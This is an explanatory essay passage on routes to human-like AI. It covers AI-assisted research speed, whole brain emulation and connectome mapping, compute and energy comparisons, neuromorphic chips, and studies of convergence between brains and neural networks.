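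Completing more tasks has not clearly made research faster. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) gives one likely reason: about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from extra processors, also applies. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the project finishes at most 1.67 times as fast, or less if people must wait for experiments or review the code.

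DeepMind's evidence was the steady rise of an internal index of its models' abilities. The company attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more computation and investment. Yet in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts may be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without extra help, and AI could be contributing a good deal by keeping the rate steady.

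## Copying the brain itself, in software and in hardware

Whole brain emulation, the most literal form of the human-cognition route, would mean copying an actual brain neuron by neuron and running the copy on a computer. Engineers have also built chips that work somewhat like neurons, mainly to save energy.

### Scan, translate and run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the job into three steps. Researchers first preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one under a microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the connections, and builds a model with rules for how each part responds to signals. Finally, a computer runs the model along with a simulated body.

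Copying the brain is appealing because it wouldn't require a theory of intelligence. A scribe can copy a book in a language he doesn't know if he can recognise the letters. Similarly, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but not an explanation of how the parts produce thought. They also liked that emulation has a clear goal, whereas in AI, they wrote, nobody could measure how far away success was.

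Copying a brain requires knowing which details affect how it works and which can be left out. An emulator of an old games console reproduces what its chips do with ones and zeros and ignores the electric currents, because small changes in a current don't turn a one into a zero or a zero into a one. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid doesn't have it, since tiny eddies can change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked scale separation at every scale. Most experts at their 2007 workshop thought that a model would need at least the individual spikes (the electrical pulses neurons send), and perhaps some of the chemistry inside each cell.

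Emulation is the most direct way to imitate the brain's mechanisms. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

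### How far the scans have got

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table shows what people in the field had achieved by late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most complete simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete, from several worms | Part of the nervous system, moving a simulated body |
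| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Single circuits |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2 percent of the brain imaged | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | Less than 0.0001 percent imaged | Feasibility tests with invented wiring |

AI made it practical to map the fly brain's wiring diagram, or connectome. In 2018, people needed an average of 11.2 hours to trace one fly neuron, so tracing the whole brain would have taken one person nearly 800 working years. For the FlyWire connectome, finished in 2024, software traced the neurons and people only corrected the results, which took about 19 minutes per neuron.

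The MICrONS consortium has mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. It had first recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons there, so researchers can compare wiring and activity in the same animal, which is rare. The map still contains many errors. By January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

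Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing a neuron cost $16,500 for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion. They expect a comprehensive mouse programme to need between $100 million and roughly $1 billion, so the cost would have to fall to roughly $1.50 to $14 a neuron, even though mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. Imaging the whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes running in parallel.

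A cheaper method may be to swell the tissue with a gel until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. In 2025 one team expanded a piece of mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that speed, about 70 such microscopes running continuously could cover a mouse brain in five years. The method also keeps the proteins in place, so researchers can label them to identify the kind of connection, which is information an electron microscope mostly doesn't show.

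### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* shows how hard the second step, from scan to model, can be. John White and his colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986 after about 15 years of work, much of it done with coloured pens on printed photographs. Forty years later, nobody has reproduced the worm's full behaviour in software.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but mostly not how one neuron's signal affects another. That effect depends on the receptors at the connection and on the ion channels that control each cell's voltage. Researchers have measured these directly in only a few worm neurons, because they have to cut the animal open and hold it still. Some signals also bypass the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift between neurons that don't touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch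 on neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring.

As many as 40 to 50 percent of the connections can also differ between two adult worms of the same age, and nobody knows how many of these differences matter.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. Its most advanced successor, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. But its designers could check only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings, and they tuned the connections until the whole network's activity resembled that of real worms. The model doesn't learn and doesn't include neuropeptides.

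The weakness of such tuning is that many different settings can produce the same behaviour. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the realistic walking was no evidence that the brain model was right.

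### Simulated flies

A better test is to predict what individual neurons do. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from the FlyWire connectome, with more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. The strength of a connection is

number of synapses × sign × *W*,

where the sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is the same for the whole brain. *W* was the only number the researchers had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends its mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

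They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, such as silencing a neuron to see whether the fly still fed. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 cases. This is the best evidence so far that researchers can learn a great deal from wiring alone. But the tests mainly covered feeding and grooming, two reflex-like behaviours with well-studied circuits. The model also falls silent without stimulation, unlike a real brain, which is always active.

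Later demonstrations have added less than their publicity suggests. The start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's published brain model is based on Shiu's, and the company had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but would first need wiring for the 99.8 percent of the mouse brain that MICrONS didn't cover. In September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome, people posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the available code and found that most demos lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

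### What the Human Brain Project delivered

The largest attempt to copy the human brain directly was the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. The neuroscientist Henry Markram proposed it as a way to simulate a whole human brain. World Finance's *The race to build a mind* puts its funding at €1 billion, the sum announced at the start, but the final budget was about €600 million.

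The project did not produce a simulated human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter protesting its aims and management, and the project then adopted more modest goals under new leadership. It delivered a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors have tested as a guide to epilepsy surgery. It also paid for two large computers modelled on neurons, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg.

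Markram's separate Swiss project, Blue Brain, came closer to the original idea by modelling 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail. Lacking a connectome, the team placed realistic neurons at random, connected those whose branches came close enough, and then removed connections until the totals matched experiments. The simulated tissue responded to a touch on the whiskers much as real tissue does. As with the worm, though, a different set of connections might have produced the same response.

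Both projects began with the third step, running a model, when the first had barely started. Their disappointing results are therefore good evidence against working in that order, but weaker evidence against emulation from a real scan.

### How much computation a brain performs

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computation would match what a brain does. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> connections, and each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of a spike, the total is between

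10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup>

operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a current accelerator chip, performs about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. One chip exceeds Carlsmith's middle figure, and 40 would reach the top of the range. Memory is a tighter limit. Storing 10<sup>14</sup> connection strengths at two bytes each takes 200 terabytes, which would fill nearly 700 chips at 288 gigabytes per chip. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory is also the tighter limit for the mouse. One chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain with simplified neurons, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory, or between four and eight chips.

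An emulation could need far more than this, because it has to reproduce the brain's mechanism as well as its results. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling a human brain at the level of spikes would take 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, rising to 10<sup>22</sup> if the model includes the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron. The first model would need 400 chips and the second four million, and probably more in practice, since such simulations often need higher numerical precision than AI does.

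If Carlsmith's middle figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is right, hardware no longer prevents machines from thinking as well as people. At that rate, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in thirty years, a fortieth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Laboratories would have enough computing power to give a machine a human lifetime of learning if they knew how the brain learns. This favours spending on the science of learning, since a discovery could be put to use without waiting for better chips, though it doesn't show that a discovery is near. Money for emulation should go to microscopes and experiments on living animals, because emulation needs measurements that nobody has made and that faster computers cannot supply.

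### Energy

A brain uses about 20 watts, or 175 kilowatt-hours a year. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling, which is enough to run a brain for about 123,000 years.

Once trained, a model can use less energy than a brain to answer a question. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to write the same reply, their brain would use 14 times as much energy as Gemini. Training adds little energy per prompt if enough people use the model. Spread over a hundred billion prompts, Llama's training comes to about 0.2 watt-hours each.

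The median prompt is short, however. A Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts, so an agent that keeps one busy for an hour can use as much energy as a brain does in nearly three days. Whether the brain is more efficient depends on how much the agent gets done in that hour.

### Chips modelled on neurons

Neuromorphic engineers try to save energy by copying how the brain's hardware works. The field goes back to Carver Mead's work on analogue chips in the 1980s. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy fetching a network's weights from separate memory, whereas a neuromorphic chip stores the weights next to the circuits that use them. In most designs, units also communicate by spikes, so a unit that receives none does almost no work.

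The measured savings vary greatly with the task and the chip used for comparison. When the company Applied Brain Research ran a program that detects a spoken keyword, Intel's Loihi chip used 109 times less power than a graphics processor, but only about five times less than a small chip designed for such tasks. In a 2021 review, Intel's researchers reported savings of several orders of magnitude on some problems suited to spikes, and little or no benefit on conventional deep networks. Intel has since built Hala Point, a machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons that draws at most 2,600 watts.

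Ishikawa (2025), in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, explains why such chips have not replaced graphics processors. A unit that can spike up to seven times in a short period sends a value from zero to seven. An ordinary chip can send the same value as a single three-bit number. Ishikawa cites a comparison by Yan and colleagues in which the spiking version used less energy only if units fired in fewer than 6.4 percent of time steps and the period was five to ten steps long. Otherwise, ordinary networks with low-precision numbers used less energy.

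Spiking networks are also hard to train. Backpropagation takes much more memory because the computer has to store and retrace every time step. Engineers often train an ordinary network on graphics processors and then convert it, so they still need the hardware they hoped to replace. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) add that the newer components vary from one to the next and that the programming tools are immature. Analogue designs could save more energy but, like Hinton's mortal computation, they give up exact copying.

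In a data centre, a graphics processor that serves a hundred users at once can also save energy by fetching each weight once and using it for all of them. A hearing aid or a small robot has only one user and a small battery, so neuromorphic chips have better prospects there. They could reduce the power a portable device needs to run a finished artificial intelligence, but so far they haven't made it easier to build one.

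### Biological limits and bad theories

Ishikawa also objects to faithful copying in general, because an exact copy would inherit the brain's faults, such as a small working memory and a tendency to look only for evidence that confirms a belief. Ishikawa points out that a network has learned in 74.7 seconds to classify the ImageNet photographs, while people take months or years to learn something comparable.

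The comparison of speed is less one-sided than it looks, because that network used a total of about 42 hours of processor time, spread across 2,048 graphics processors, and more than a million labelled pictures. A child needs far fewer examples, and most people who study the brain would like to copy that ability. Software would also remove some of the brain's limits, since a faster computer could speed up an emulation, but the emulation would still have a small working memory. To enlarge it, engineers would have to know how it works, and emulation was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

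In his statement for Fellous and colleagues, Brad Aimone says whole-brain data can weed out "toy ideas" about cognition. He also points to supercomputers and brain-sized neuromorphic machines as tools for testing theories, and he wants researchers to take the brain's randomness and variety of cells seriously instead of simplifying them away.

Work on the fly's eye supports him. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. Although they hadn't trained it to match recordings of neurons, many of its units responded as the corresponding cells do in real flies. When they altered the wiring or the signs of the connections, the match got much worse. A theory of how flies see motion now has to match dozens of known cell types, which is much harder than giving a plausible account of a few recordings.

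No such test is yet possible for the human abilities that interest AI researchers. Only one cubic millimetre of human cortex has been mapped at this resolution, and people had fully checked 104 of its neurons by late 2025. Even in mice, light scatters too much for microscopes to record single cells deep in the brain. For some years, then, whole-brain data will be most useful for testing ideas about how small animals see, move and feed. Researchers who want to know how people reason will have to rely mostly on psychology and coarser recordings, which make it harder to rule out the toy ideas that Aimone wants to be rid of.

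## Whether the two routes end in similar minds

If every good enough learner ended up thinking much as people do, nobody would need to copy the brain, and the choice of route would mainly affect how much effort it takes to build the machine. But if good learners can end up with very different minds, as Karpathy expects of his "ghosts", the choice also affects what kind of machine the builders get.

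Researchers look for evidence by comparing machines with brains, with people's behaviour and with other machines. A machine may resemble a brain because the problem favours a solution that both reached separately, which is called convergence, or because engineers borrowed the solution from people. Only convergence suggests that engineers could ignore human cognition and still build a human-like machine.

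### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known case of convergence is temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Barto worked out years before anyone matched it to the brain. The method gives each situation *s* a value *V*(*s*), an estimate of the reward still to come. When the learner moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it calculates a prediction error,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

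where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. It then moves *V*(*s*) a little in the direction of the error.

Suppose a light always comes on just before an animal gets a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. After enough repetitions the light has a value of 1, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The animal still can't predict the light, so the error of 1 now occurs when the light comes on. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

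Wolfram Schultz recorded the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine-releasing neurons. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice then didn't come, they went quiet at the moment it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published a paper describing the match with temporal difference learning.

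In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved reinforcement learning by having a program predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Three years later Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice vary as this method would predict, with some responding as if they expected large rewards and others small ones.

The two discoveries were not fully independent, because Sutton and Barto were partly trying to explain experiments on how animals learn. Some neuroscientists also dispute the match. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported that dopamine release in mice better fitted a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause. Even if brains and machines share a learning rule, they may learn very different things. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, learned using temporal differences but could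 only play backgammon.

### Networks that predict the visual cortex

Researchers can use vision to compare what brains and machines have learned. They show the same photographs to a monkey and a neural network, and record from neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region that helps it recognise objects. They then fit a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units to predict each neuron's response, and test it on new photographs.

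Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex well. These networks even outperformed a network trained directly to predict the neurons, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted brain activity better.

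Part of this match comes from the design of convolutional networks, whose layout was copied from the visual cortex. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) found that some convolutional networks matched brain recordings fairly well before any training. Vision transformers, which have much less of that layout built in, reached a similar level after training on enough pictures, so their match is better evidence of convergence.

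The match then stopped improving. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and compared them with recordings from four visual areas. If *C* is the training computation in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations, the average match with the brain followed

0.48 − 0.55*C*<sup>−0.16</sup>,

so no amount of computation would raise it above 0.48 out of a possible 1. They also measured how closely the networks' confusions between objects resembled those of primates. This score followed

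1 − 1.4*C*<sup>−0.06</sup>,

which approaches a perfect match, but very slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes 2<sup>1/0.06</sup>, or about 100,000, times as much computation. A network can therefore come to make more human-like mistakes while its units match the brain no better. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, it becomes outwardly more familiar but not inwardly.

Linsley and colleagues report that, in a public collection of models, the match with IT cortex improved until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, then declined as accuracy rose further. At the 70 percent mark, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that labels ImageNet pictures better than people do, matched IT cortex only about as well as a small network from 2019.

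Linsley and colleagues suspect that the more accurate networks use features that brains don't. In an online game, people marked the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match, from a network of moderate accuracy, captured about half of the variation in the human marks. More accurate networks relied increasingly on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. A watermark can help a network identify an object if one agency supplied most of the pictures of it, even though the watermark has nothing to do with the object.

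Other recordings show more similarity between machines and brains. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compared versions of DINOv3, a family of vision networks, with recordings of human brains. Larger versions matched the higher visual areas better. Versions trained on the kind of photographs people take also matched better than those trained on satellite or cell images, so part of the similarity depends on training the network on something like human visual experience. The studies may disagree because human brain scans combine the activity of very many neurons, which could hide differences that electrodes in a monkey's brain pick up, but nobody has settled the matter.

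### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, they converge on the same representation of the world, whether they learn from pictures or from text. A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes for each input. Huh and colleagues argue that many representations are good enough for one task but few are good enough for a great many tasks, so capable general systems have less room to differ.

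Because separately trained networks keep the same features in different units, Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If *A* is the set of neighbours in the vision model and *B* the set in the language model, the item's score is

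(number of items in both *A* and *B*) / 10.

For example, a lighthouse with three neighbours in common scores 0.3. The models' overall score is the average across all items. It would be 1 if all the neighbours matched and about 0.01 if the neighbours were random.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also agreed more with one another. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, which is 16 times chance but means the two models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score was a sign of large differences or of strong agreement hidden by noise.

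Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement between a vision model and a language model almost disappeared in larger collections, falling from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of material still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections.

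When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods along with the collection, the agreement between pictures and text held steady. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 250 words, so missing description does not fully explain the difference. Among the 55 language models they tested, agreement with vision had stopped rising in recent ones that are better at reasoning.

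Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, looked for a different problem, which is that large networks can seem similar by chance. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and measured how high the scores still went. If *t* is the score that only 5 percent of shuffled comparisons exceed, a real score *s* becomes

(*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

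or zero if *s* is below *t*. A score of 0.7 that looks impressive becomes 0.25 if shuffled captions can reach 0.6.

After this correction, measures that compare the whole layout of two representations no longer showed a clear trend towards convergence. The correlation between one such measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is itself a coarse measure. Both results fit a limited convergence, in which different models all place a lighthouse closer to a tower than to a lizard.

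Some of the similarity also comes from the shared design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Network size can inflate this measure, so the exact figures deserve caution. But similarity that exists before training can't come from what the models learned about the world.

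### Why better language models predict readers worse

People tend to read a word more slowly when they don't expect it. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is the same quantity as the loss in pretraining. If language models came to predict words as people do, better models should also predict reading times better.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested this with 17 models of 124 million to 66 billion weights. They used reading times from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories, and from ten people whose eyes were tracked by a camera as they read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the reading times from simple facts such as word length, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction. In all three families of models, the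 smallest model improved the prediction most, and each larger one improved it less.

The larger models predicted reading times especially poorly for names. Suppose a text says that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. A small model might give "Tupelo" a probability of one in a thousand, a surprisal of about 10 bits, and correctly predict that many readers will slow down. A large model that has learned the fact might give it a probability of one half, a surprisal of 1 bit, and wrongly predict that they won't. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what developers now use.

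One possible explanation was that large models had memorised the test passages. Oh, Zhu and Schuler ruled this out as the main cause in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025). They trained three small models on text that shared at most 11 consecutive tokens with any passage, and the larger models still did worse on all five sets of reading data.

The trend is less consistent in Chinese. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with three eye-tracking datasets. The table shows how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time. The rows can't be compared with each other because the datasets differ in size.

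| Text | 14 million weights | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel and worse on the other texts once they passed a certain size. A researcher who used only one of these sets could have reached either conclusion, depending on which set it was.

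The disagreement with readers may reflect how eyes move more than how people understand language. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, note that readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on their first look at a word. They must plan the next eye movement before they fully work out the sentence so far, so they may rely on quick guesses from the last word or two. In data from 470 readers, the frequencies of single words and word pairs predicted reading times better than those of longer sequences. Language models fitted reading times best at the stage of training when their predictions most resembled these simple statistics.

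If so, large models may still contain something like a reader's quick guess. Researchers can read off a network's provisional guess at any of its layers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) compared such guesses from 21 models with 15 sets of human data. Inner layers of large models predicted the human data at least as well as small models did. Early layers tended to match fast measures, such as the first look at a word, and later layers tended to match slower ones, such as the time people take to choose which of two words continues a sentence.

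*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that this analysis picked the best layer for each set of data and judged the fit on the same data. One of the dozens of layers may fit well by luck. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) gives partial support. The internal numbers of early layers predicted first looks better than surprisal did, but surprisal better predicted total reading time.

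Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the mismatch between language models and human readers to the models' memory. Language models remember far more of what they have read than people do, and can look back at every earlier word in a text. People stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, while models predict only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can track several readings at once. On this account, the mismatch does not necessarily mean that models understand language in an alien way, since a person with a perfect memory might also be a poor guide to how other people read.

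### Making models more human-like on purpose

If similarity doesn't come with scale, engineers can train for it. Linsley and colleagues trained vision networks to name the object in a picture and to rely on the parts of the picture that people had marked. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that this improved the networks' match with IT cortex and removed the trade-off between accuracy and predicting brain activity.

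AligNet, a method published in *Nature* in 2025, also made networks more useful. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They started with human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out, and adjusted a vision model until its choices matched people's 61.7 percent of the time. The best possible score was about 67 percent, because people often disagree. The researchers then applied this model to a much larger number of pictures and trained other networks to reproduce its answers and its confidence in them.

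The networks improved most on broad categories. Before the training, one treated lizards as similar to some plants because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed them with other animals. On a new test of broad categories, the networks' agreement with the majority of people rose from 36–57 percent before training to 66–69 percent after it. This exceeded the 62 percent agreement among people, which is possible because a network can learn the majority's answer, while each person sometimes departs from it.

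The researchers then tested whether the networks could learn a new category from a single labelled picture. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that people recognise but networks often get wrong. This is good evidence that some human structure is worth copying. But the tests used categories people invented, which gives human-like networks an advantage. Linsley and colleagues think non-human strategies may be very valuable elsewhere, such as in analysing medical images.

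Centaur applies output imitation to human decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, call it a foundation model of human cognition. They further trained a Llama language model with 70 billion weights on Psych-101, a written record of more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models in nearly all of these experiments. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, for example from spaceships to magic carpets.

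Critics accept that Centaur predicts people's choices but deny that this makes it a model of thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data that people didn't produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a test based only on outputs can't show whether a system thinks as people do.

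Tests outside the training data can reveal the difference. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory task in which people typically recall about seven digits, and it recalled 256. Training on millions of human choices had not removed the kind of superhuman memory that Oh and Linzen describe. Centaur's designers wanted to predict people, not to build a better problem solver, so its success is little evidence of whether human-like choices make a machine more capable.

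### What each route can take from this

Convergence gives supporters of the human-cognition route some help with Clément Ader's problem of telling essential features from accidents of biology. If engineers independently develop a method that also evolved in the brain, as they may have done with prediction errors, the method probably isn't an accident. But engineers don't need to copy a method they have already found. Brain research saves them more work where people still outperform machines.

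Supporters of the digital route can point out that vision networks kept improving at recognising objects after their match with the brain had levelled off. Machines can evidently become more skilful without becoming more like the brain. But skill doesn't guarantee human-like judgement, since Go programs that could beat any person still lost to a trick that a novice can learn to avoid.

AligNet suggests that builders can add some human-like structure to a finished network with a modest amount of human data, which makes the original choice of route less final. Builders also have to choose which human traits to add. Human categories helped networks learn from one example, but a human-sized memory would make a language model a better model of how people read and a worse assistant.

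For some purposes, a different mind is more useful than a similar one. Suppose a doctor misses 10 percent of tumours, and so does a machine that checks the same scans. If the machine makes the same mistakes as the doctor, together they still miss 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1 percent.
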